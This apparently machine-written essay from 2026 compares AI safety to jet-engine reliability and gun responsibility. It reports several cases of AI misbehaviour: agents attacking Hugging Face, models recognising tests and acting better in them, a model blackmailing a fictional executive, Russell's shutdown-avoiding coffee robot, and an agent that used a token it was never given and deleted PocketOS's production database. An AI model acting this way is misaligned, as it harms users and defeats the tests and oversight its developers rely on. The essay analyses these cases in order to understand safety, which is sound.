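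### Too early to worry

The claim about timing is reasonable for turbojets. Frank Whittle patented a design in 1930 and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so an engineer in 1920 had no turbojet to test. LeCun said in 2023 that until someone had a "semi credible design" for superhuman AI, discussing its safety was like discussing the sex of angels. In 2016 he had put any risk at least a few decades away. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied that this estimate was probably right and that people who worried about AI had been saying so all along.

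Ten years later, both of them look too relaxed about the date. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a model the company's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity for the first time. With suitable tools and access, the model can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. A few weeks earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

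LeCun could answer that none of this is the superhuman AI he was talking about. He told TIME that large language models were an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. If he is right, much of today's safety work may not carry over, just as work on piston engines in 1920 would have taught little about turbojets. But whatever comes later, companies have to make their current systems safe. The right comparison for 2026 is probably the 1950s, when jets were carrying passengers and engineers could study their failures. This comparison undermines the claim about timing but supports the claim about method, because engineers now have AI systems to test and repair.

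### How jet engines became reliable

Early jet engines failed often. SKYbrary's *Engine Failure During Takeoff*, an article on an aviation safety site, gives a 1960s rate of about 40 in-flight shutdowns per 100,000 flight hours, or roughly one per engine per year. The rate for current engines is below 1 per 100,000 flight hours. Other sources show a similar decline, though they cover different fleets and mostly count engine hours instead of flight hours.

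| Engines | Shutdowns per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Early jets (AirlineRatings, a consumer site) | 90 |
| Jets of the 1960s (SKYbrary) | 40 |
| US airline fleet, 1981 | 25 |
| Twin-engine jets on long routes, around 2000 (Defense Daily, a trade publication) | 1 |
| The GE90, a large modern engine (AirlineRatings) | 0.1 |

Some of the improvement came from testing engines in worse conditions than they normally meet. According to AirlineRatings, testing a new engine takes up to two years. In one test the engine has to keep running while engineers pour in 4.5 tons of water a minute, and in another they fire three quarters of a ton of hail into it in 30 seconds.

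Regulators also wanted a record of reliable service. The US regulator, the FAA (Federal Aviation Administration), limits how far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from the nearest suitable airport. Under its guidance from the 1980s and 1990s, permission to fly up to 120 minutes away normally required 250,000 engine hours of reliable operation in the world fleet. Permission for 180 minutes normally required at least another year of reliable flying under the 120-minute limit. Before each extension, engines therefore had to prove reliable on routes where a failure was easier to survive.

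Investigators learned from the failures that did happen. In 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crash killed 112 of the 296 people on board. Nearly three months later a farmer found most of the disk in a cornfield, and investigators traced the break to a flaw formed when the titanium was made. The FAA then ordered inspections of similar disks.

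Manufacturers also pooled what they learned. In 1991 the Aerospace Industries Association gave the FAA a study of better ways to identify, rank and resolve engine safety problems, because airlines were adding aircraft quickly, which created more chances for an accident. The committee behind the study still collects data on engine hazards, and the association shares the lessons with manufacturers to use in new designs.

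Redundancy did the rest. An eight-hour flight on two engines adds up to 16 engine hours. At one shutdown per 100,000 engine hours, as Defense Daily calculates, about one such flight in 6,200 loses an engine. For the aircraft to lose all power, the other engine must also fail before it lands. If it is three hours from an airport, the chance of losing both is

(16 × 0.00001) × (3 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.000000005

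or about one flight in 200 million. With 1,000 such flights a day, this would happen about once in 570 years. At the 1960s rate of 40 per 100,000, the same sum gives one flight in 130,000, or nearly three a year. So it made sense to keep twin-engine aircraft close to airports in those days. Three engines were a different matter, and in 1964, according to Smithsonian Magazine, three-engine jets became exempt from any such limit.

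The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. Both stop if the fuel runs out, and in 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of an airliner that had just left New York. The Iowa crash was similar, since one broken disk disabled three hydraulic systems. The risk of such shared failures is presumably why the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the later rule on flights far from airports, also covers fuel exhaustion, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure.

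LeCun told TIME that airliners became "super safe" through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. The magazine added an editor's note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Cars followed the same pattern, with many more deaths. Driving a mile in the United States is far safer than it was a century ago, but well over three million people have died on American roads. Learning from failures therefore works as a safety plan only if society can withstand the failures.

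### What made repair possible

Engineers could fix jet engines because they usually knew when one had failed. A crew notices a shutdown at once, and the airline reports it. Failures of AI systems can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in from January 2026 that the company discovered in August, after its first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found no other cases as serious, which is reassuring, but it relied on one AI model to recognise misbehaviour by others. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a gap in the company's automated filters that went unnoticed for eleven months.

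Most engine failures were also survivable, so engineers had many harmless failures to learn from. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reviewed more than five and a half million flight hours by turbofan aircraft between 2008 and 2012. Engine-related incidents occurred about once every 20,000 hours, or around 275 times in all. The bureau found little or no risk of an accident in 98 percent of them, and none of the incidents injured anyone.

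The AI failures of 2026 were survivable too, and companies learned from them, but they may have been mild because the systems were weak. However badly a jet engine fails, the crash can kill only the people on board and people on the ground beneath it. Nobody knows of a similar limit for AI, and the possible damage grows as the systems become more capable and people connect them to more things.

A failed engine leaves evidence, such as a cracked disk, and a metallurgist can tell where the crack began. Explanations of what a model did are harder to confirm, and Anthropic had to revise its account of its own incidents. But AI researchers, unlike crash investigators, can restart a model from a saved point, change one detail and run the same failure a thousand times.

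Engines of the same design also didn't usually fail all at once. They have the same weaknesses but wear at different rates, so the oldest tend to fail first and regulators can order inspections of the rest. Copies of an AI model don't wear, so a message that leads one copy to misbehave may well do the same to every other copy that receives it that day. This uniformity also makes repair faster, because a developer can replace a faulty model everywhere within hours, while an airline has to bring in its aircraft one by one.

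Finally, an engine on a test stand behaves much as it will in the air. Volkswagen's diesel cars were a famous exception. In 2015 the company admitted that they contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software on purpose, but AI models have learned to recognise many tests without anyone intending it.

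### Three hundred clean trials

A simple piece of statistics, known as the rule of three, shows how much a run of successful tests can prove. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

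(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. A system that fails once in a hundred times would still pass all 300 trials about 5 percent of the time. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need three million such trials.

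Aviation can meet demands of this size. If an engine type completed the FAA's 250,000 hours without a shutdown, the upper bound on its shutdown rate would be 1.2 per 100,000 hours. According to Defense Daily, operators had to demonstrate a rate of 2 per 100,000 hours for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, so this engine would do better than required.

Anthropic reported break-ins in six of 141,006 AI runs, or about 4 in 100,000. If the runs were independent, a test of 300 similar runs would have had a 99 percent chance of finding no break-ins. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one would have required about 70,000 runs.

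The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and running more trials can't correct for a difference between the two. A model might recognise 98 percent of tests and behave perfectly in those, but do something harmful 5 percent of the time when it believes a situation is real. Its failure rate in tests would be 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent, and it would have a 74 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If it did, the testers would report an upper bound of 1 percent for a model that fails 5 percent of the time in real use.

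Models can behave worse when they believe a situation is real. Claude Opus 4, for example, blackmailed a fictional executive far more often after concluding that the situation was real. Models can also behave worse when they think they are in a simulation. A good test result can be hard to explain because the model may have recognized the test, a problem engine makers never face. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a test, but disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains it.

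### The car without brakes

LeCun's claim that nobody would build the unsafe version is true of a car's brakes but not of its safety belts. Drivers need brakes at every junction, so nobody would buy a car without them. But carmakers sold cars without safety belts for more than half a century, and the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. A belt matters only in a crash, so people can drive for years without missing it.

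Some AI safeguards are like a car's brakes. A model that ignores ordinary instructions is useless, so developers have a strong commercial reason to fix it. Containment during tests and monitoring for behaviour that occurs in 4 runs out of 100,000 are more like seat belts, because customers don't notice when they are missing.

Muehlhauser objected to a different part of LeCun's post, the statement that an AI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable" to take over the world. He said that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI, and that the worry was that AI systems would do harm as a side effect of pursuing other goals. He quoted Stuart Russell's account of how this happens. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care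 about one of those variables.

For example, a factory's control system might have 100 units of electricity to divide between its machines and the filters on its chimney. If the objective includes only output, every unit that goes to the filters lowers the score, so the best solution gives them none. The system can then poison the neighbours simply because its designers forgot to include smoke in the objective, which is a much easier mistake to make than building a car without brakes.

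Russell and LeCun argued about this on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun and Anthony Zador published their article on why AI would not want to dominate. Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and it can press a button that disables that person. If the chance is 1 percent, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99 to 100 percent, so the best plan includes pressing it.

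LeCun replied that someone would have to be unbelievably stupid to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective, and incompetent not to leave a way of adding more later. The numbers partly support this, since the robot leaves the button alone if the penalty for disabling a person exceeds 1 percent of the value of the coffee. But the designers can't set that penalty unless they know the button exists, or at least think of the kind of harm it does. LeCun's second safeguard, adding terms later, is repair again, and it works only if the first mistake is survivable.

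LeCun also said in 2023 that, at worst, developers would fail to find a way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. OpenAI interrupted its work twice in 2026 for safety reasons, which is some evidence that companies will hold back. But its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Unlike a jet engine, which can't leave the test stand, an AI system can do damage elsewhere while people are testing it, and a decision not to deploy it would come too late to prevent that damage.

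Companies also have to consider their competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and it wants common rules for that reason. In August Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but that neither was stopping. So even careful companies could build the unsafe version if each worried about falling behind.

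### Would you board this plane?

People who fear AI also compare it to aircraft. In a 2023 New York Times essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers whether they would board a plane if half of the engineers who built it said there was a 10 percent chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board.

The number comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which received responses from 738 AI researchers, about 17 percent of those it had contacted. The median answer was a 10 percent chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. A broader question, about AI leading to such an outcome for any reason, had a median of 5 percent, even though the broader outcome can't be less likely than the narrower one. Different random groups answered the two questions, so the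 mismatch doesn't mean that any individual was inconsistent, but it does show that the estimates are rough.

An aircraft engineer who warned of a 10 percent risk could point to stress calculations and test results. The AI researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist yet, and most of them had no part in building the leading systems. A passenger can also easily stay at home and miss only a holiday, but nobody can opt out of a world with advanced AI. Giving up the technology altogether could mean losing new medicines and much else.

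Still, the comparison holds even if the survey is far off. If the true figure were a hundred times smaller, the plane would crash on one flight in a thousand. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so that rate would mean about 100 crashes a day, which no regulator would allow. The comparison therefore supports asking for good evidence before departure. LeCun agrees, since he called it stupid to fly an untested jet, but he doesn't believe anyone would try.

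### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the strongest general case that people can make AI safe in the usual way. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They reject the view of AI as a separate species, and expect its effects to depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt it, which is slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

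Narayanan and Kapoor use this to answer stories about a system that takes its goal too literally. The system would have to make less important decisions reliably long before anyone let it make important ones, and without common sense it would fail at those earlier decisions. The FAA treated engines similarly when it required a year on 120-minute routes before allowing 180-minute routes.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to inferring from gradual impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from this continuity that AI is normal. The impacts may be gradual only at first. This is a fair criticism of the prediction, though it doesn't show that a sudden change is coming.

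The stepwise approach has a more specific weakness. An engine's third hour from an airport is much the same as its second, so good behaviour in the second hour is strong evidence about the third. An AI agent with more permissions can do things it couldn't do before, and its earlier record is weak evidence of whether it will do them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, when no one had trusted them with an important decision.

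The aftermath fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, because other companies searched their own records and OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models. The aviation industry learned from accidents in roughly the same way, although nobody died in this case.

### Safety cases and outside reviewers

AI developers are now trying to borrow aviation's safety methods. The most prominent is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for documentation of this kind before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that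 they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises most safety cases for AI for using the name without the method. The typical argument is that a model is safe to release because testers have not found it doing anything bad. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the test planes don't crash. The paper argues that if none of the techniques carry over, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI. This applies Bartha's test to a method instead of a machine. The rule of three also supports the criticism, since tests without failures prove little by themselves.

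OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism, because they apply during training and not just before release. The harder part to address is that developers mostly have to run a model to find out what a change in its training did, whereas an engineer can calculate how thickening a turbine blade changes the stresses in it.

The most practical idea to borrow is containment. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's abilities as reasons for new precautions. The company had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under the new procedures, monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm,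 they must pause the run.

The repair was incomplete. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training has since run without a live internet connection, the company continually uses its strongest models to search for holes in the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is the off switch that LeCun's imaginary car lacked, and it is a good one, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the order, and noticing the problem can take much longer.

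Aviation also doesn't let manufacturers decide for themselves whether their engines are safe. The nearest equivalent in AI is outside review, such as the one METR published in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, when it had previously been rated "very low" by the company. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the same problems among its limitations, including the possibility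 that models recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities change suddenly with scale.

The review was less independent than an air accident investigation. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Outside access has since improved. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules for settling disputes and publishing results. This access still depends on an agreement with the company being examined, whereas an airline can't choose whether to have its crash investigated.

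METR's main reason for calling the risk low, that the models are not capable enough, will also stop being true as models improve, whereas a million safe hours remain good evidence about an engine of the same design. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much greater access to the company's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

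## Loaded firearms: stored danger and the person who sets it off

When a gun kills someone, it has usually worked as its maker intended, unlike a jet engine, which has usually malfunctioned. This difference makes it harder to say who should have prevented a gun death, and people use the gun analogy to argue for opposite conclusions about AI.

One argument uses the slogan of the National Rifle Association, the American gun-rights group, that guns don't kill people, people do. Applied to AI, it puts the danger and the blame on users. Another argument uses the example of a loaded gun left on a table in a house with children. The gun is dangerous although nobody means any harm, and whoever left it there is at fault. By the same reasoning, the people who built an AI system or gave it access to things it could damage are to blame.

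### Are artifacts neutral?

The slogan rests on the neutrality thesis, the claim that artifacts are neither good nor bad and that only their users are. Most philosophers of technology reject it. Joseph Pitt defended it in a 2014 paper named after the slogan, and Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. If artifacts contain values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values from the artifacts.
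2. Nobody can identify values from artifacts.
3. So artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt's best-known example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner, the planner Robert Moses made them too low for buses in order to keep Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt asks where anyone can see the racism on the blueprint. The drawing shows the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks either number as a value. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act, so on this view any racism was Moses's and not a property of the bridges.

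Miller rejects both premises. Values can be present without being noticed, as with the bars that divide some city benches into single seats and stop homeless people from sleeping on them. People can often identify values by asking what a feature is for. Miller says that an artifact embodies a value if it has features that a function serving that value requires and that have no other reasonable justification. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, thinks Miller's objections fail but also rejects the second premise. A description of a bridge as a bridge has to include its purpose, not just its weights and dimensions, and investigators can find out what that purpose is.

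These replies count against Pitt's general claim that artifacts *cannot* embody values, which a single counterexample would refute. They do less to settle whether guns are neutral, because a critic of Pitt's claim can accept that some artifacts are. A person can use the same gun to commit murder, hunt or defend their home. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) proposes a more practical standard. Almost nobody thinks that values are literally inside objects, so critics should instead show that a design gives good reason to expect certain effects when people use it. The dispute is then about likelihoods, which evidence can help to settle.

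Even if Pitt is right, the slogan's political conclusion doesn't follow. Plastic explosive also passes Pitt's test, yet few people want ordinary shops to sell it. Heyndels notes that developers can use the neutrality thesis to evade responsibility for what their technology does. But saying that "the values are in the user" doesn't explain what will happen if a million users get the tool.

### A person with a gun

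The sociologist Bruno Latour thought that both sides of the American gun debate wrongly assume that the person and the gun have fixed natures before the person picks up the gun. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he describes opponents of guns as believing that a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal, and the NRA as treating the gun as a tool that only speeds up what its owner would have done anyway.

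Latour imagines an angry person who wants revenge, isn't strong enough to take it, and reaches for a gun. The person may use the gun merely as a tool for the original plan, or the gun's purpose may take over. Latour thinks it is more common for a new goal to appear, as when someone who only wanted to injure now wants to kill. The actor is then the person and the gun together, and Latour concludes that they must share responsibility.

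In *Morality in Design*, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2008) says the agency behind a shooting lies "in the assembly of both" gun and shooter, because a gun makes its holder a potential gunman and the other person a potential victim. He doesn't deny human responsibility, and he accepts that artifacts can't deliberately do anything. But fewer fights would end in murder in a society without guns, which is hard to explain if guns only carry out decisions people have already made.

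Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reply that having an influence is not the same as being an agent. A path through an Alpine valley influences where people walk but has no intentions. Their "Weak Neutrality Thesis" is that artifacts sometimes affect how we should judge an action but are never moral agents and never responsible for their effects. Miller has a different doubt, since people experience guns differently. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in the military and felt no more like a gunman than if it had been a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later.

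Peterson and Spahn are right about responsibility, because blaming a gun achieves nothing. But Latour's most useful point, which holds even if guns aren't agents, is that what people do depends partly on what they are holding. The effect can vary from person to person. DeCosse says in *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan* that owning a gun can encourage either responsible or violent habits. If armed fights kill more people than unarmed ones, anyone who hands out guns is partly responsible for the extra deaths.

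Peterson and Spahn also rely on the claim that artifacts are passive and only their designers and inventors act. This is true of a bridge or a bomb, but less obviously true of an AI agent that picks a target its developers never considered. Such an agent may still not be a *moral* agent, but the reason would have to be something other than passivity.

### Misuse, and models that anyone can download

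The slogan fits AI best in cases of misuse. If a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive letter and sends it to pensioners, the fraudster is to blame. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a qualified version of this position. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes his 2024 dissent in a case about an AI writing service that could generate consumer reviews. Ferguson held that the provider of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is in the wrong only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. His standard places more responsibility on the provider than the slogan does.

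A company that runs a model on its own servers is a bit like the owner of a shooting range, who can watch the customers and throw some of them out. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests and pass it on. Publishing weights is more like publishing plans for a gun that people can print at home than like selling guns, except that copying the weights costs almost nothing.

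Some gun-rights writers think restrictions on AI will fail, as they think gun restrictions do. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* responds to a campaign for a ban on superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. The writer concedes that such rules might work for a while, because a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a big illegal gun factory. But the writer expects computing to keep getting cheaper, and gives the example of the calculator, which was once half the size of a city block and is now a phone app. Once people can develop advanced AI in "mom's basement", the writer argues, a ban will no longer stop them, just as action against large manufacturers can't stop people from 3D-printing guns.

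This is a good argument against relying on a ban forever. It is a weaker argument against restrictions in general, because a leaky restriction can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose that 1,000 people want to use a certain model for an attack, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

If a restriction keeps the model from nine out of ten of them, 100 remain, and the chance falls to about 10 percent. The restriction helps less if the people who get around it are also the most capable. If each of those 100 has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39 percent. This calculation also leaves out the people who would have used the model well, and gun owners would rightly want them counted.

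Timing matters more when restricting AI model weights than when restricting guns. A government can buy back or confiscate some of the guns in circulation, but it has little hope of recovering a file that thousands of people have copied, so a restriction on weights has to come before publication.

The writer does support some limits, such as keeping AI away from dams, power plants, explosives and, in most situations, weapons, and restricting the resources an AI program can use. These limits are like rules about where people may leave a loaded gun, which is the subject of the other argument.

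### The gun on the table

Written out, that argument is:

1. The gun would fire if someone pulled the trigger.
2. Someone in the house, perhaps a child, might well pull it.
3. The owner knew this or should have known it, and could easily have locked the gun away.
4. So the owner is at fault for leaving it there, even if nobody ever touches it.

Step 1 describes a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard. The gun's disposition depends on its present state: a cartridge in the chamber and a working trigger, spring and firing pin. Anyone who knows guns can open it and look, and taking out the cartridge removes the danger.

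Creating the conditions that should trigger a disposition doesn't always show whether a thing has it. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the current whenever something touches the wire, so nobody can show that the wire is live by touching it. Volkswagen's emissions software caused the same problem, and so does a model that detects tests and behaves better in them.

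The argument carries over to AI in one important respect. A model can have a harmful disposition that nobody has set off yet, which is a reason for care whatever goals the model has, if any. But a gun has a single, known trigger, while a model responds to text, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different sequences of ten words. Trying a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a trillionth. Testers don't need to try them all, because most are gibberish and similar requests often get similar answers. However, they can't look inside a model to confirm that it has no harmful disposition, as they could check that a gun isn't loaded.

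An ordinary request may also be a trigger. If somebody has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of picking up the gun on the table and firing it, the chance of a shot within a year is about 3.6 percent. An AI system that receives 10,000 requests a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off something harmful, will do harm about once every ten days. Most of these failures may be much less serious than a gunshot, but the AI system has many more chances to fail.

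Both differences affect step 3. Not knowing that a gun is loaded is a poor excuse, since checking takes a few seconds. Developers seem less to blame if they honestly don't know which request will make a model do harm, but they still have reason to take precautions if they know that there are triggers they haven't found. Similarly, someone who leaves an unexploded shell on the table isn't excused by not knowing what will set it off. Developers can't simply lock the system away as they could a gun, because it is useful only while people can reach it, but they can limit what the system itself can reach.

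### The only free variable?

In online discussions of AI safety, some people defend the neutrality thesis for older technology but reject it for AI. They argue that the person using a knife or a gun is the only free variable, whereas an intelligent system is itself another variable.

At the moment of use, what a gun does depends almost entirely on the person holding it, because a working gun fires where it is pointed, whoever pulls the trigger. With AI agents, the same instruction can lead to very different actions. In the security tests of 2026, Google's Gemini stopped when its targets turned out to be real, while most of OpenAI's agents carried on. An agent also chooses intermediate steps that no person may have chosen or even thought of.

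Guns also vary before anyone uses them, though. Manufacturers decide how heavy the trigger is and whether a child can release the safety catch, and even a knife's designer has to consider how it might slip. Calling the second variable "free" is also misleading if it suggests that nobody controls it. Developers shape a model's behavior through training and users decide what it may access, so the second variable adds people who might be responsible.

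### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds. The next day PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

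The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, where programmers test changes away from the live system. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, a string of characters that works like a key, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.

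The agent sent one command to delete a volume that held live customer data, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The backups seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands without a request from the user, but that rule was about commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it prohibited deleting a database only by implication. Crane calls the answer a confession, but a model composes such an answer after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the model acted. The command itself,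 which both Crane and Railway published, is much better evidence.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company recovered the database. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one (Railway, 2026). Tom's Hardware took Railway's account as an admission that the company was partly to blame.

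According to the slogan, a person must have done this. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while many people online blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). All of them could point to someone who had been careless, but nobody could point to a person who had decided to delete the database. The slogan assumes that there is a gunman, and here the parts of a shooting were spread across four companies and a piece of software:

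| Part of a shooting | What corresponds to it at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Making the gun | Anthropic trained the model, and Cursor's makers built the agent around it |
| Loading it | Railway issued a token with full powers, and PocketOS kept it |
| Leaving it within reach | PocketOS stored the token in a file that the agent could read |
| Leaving the safety catch off | Railway's older route deleted data at once |
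| Aiming | The agent chose the volume, apparently thinking that deleting it would affect only the staging environment |
| Firing | The agent sent the command |

The gun on the table is a better comparison. A token in a file does nothing until somebody uses it, and PocketOS left this one where an agent could find it. Crane says the company had no idea what the token could do and would never have stored it otherwise. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that the process of creating one didn't make the choice obvious. So PocketOS was like someone who keeps a real gun in a drawer, thinking it is a starting pistol. The company is less at fault than the owner of the gun on the table, though it could have checked what the token allowed.

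The comparison breaks down because a child finds a gun by chance, whereas this agent met an obstacle and went looking for a key. Putting a gun in a drawer gives some protection from a child who wanders past the table, but much less from someone searching the house. Nobody had asked for the deletion, either. The agent was asked to do routine work and chose the steps itself.

A token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletion or a question to the user would each have prevented the immediate loss. Each omission was therefore a cause, though that doesn't mean everyone was equally to blame. It seems fair to expect most from those who could easily have prevented the damage and knew enough to do so. Railway could protect all its customers with one change, which it made within days.

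Brinsa separates the instructions an agent receives from the access it has. The PocketOS agent broke its instructions but never exceeded its access. Access determines how much damage an agent can do. Crane similarly concluded that written rules can't be the only safeguard and that the systems an agent calls have to enforce the limits. Gun owners likewise don't rely on telling their children to leave the gun alone.

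In September Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Brinsa, Ferguson added that when companies said an AI system had escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what people told it to do. The PocketOS deletion is a counterexample, because nobody told the agent to delete anything. But Ferguson is right that calling an agent "rogue" explains very little, because people gave it the access it used. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another accident, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

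### Chatbots and the person holding the weapon

Unlike a gun, a chatbot can talk to the person using it. Before chatbots, the closest equivalent was probably a book. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) describes how James Perry, a street preacher who had never killed anyone, murdered three people for money in 1993. Perry followed at least 20 instructions from *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*. A court convicted both Perry and the man who had hired him. The victims' families also sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder, and Paladin settled for millions of dollars. Blaming the publisher did not make Perry less guilty, and Perry's guilt did not make the man who hired him less guilty, although the slogan implies that only one person can be to blame.

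Some AI companies have responded to lawsuits over violent deaths by arguing that the US First Amendment protects their models' output as speech. But a chatbot's reply differs from a book, which a publisher can read before selling and which is the same for every buyer. Nobody at the company reads the reply before the user does, and it depends on what the user has already said.

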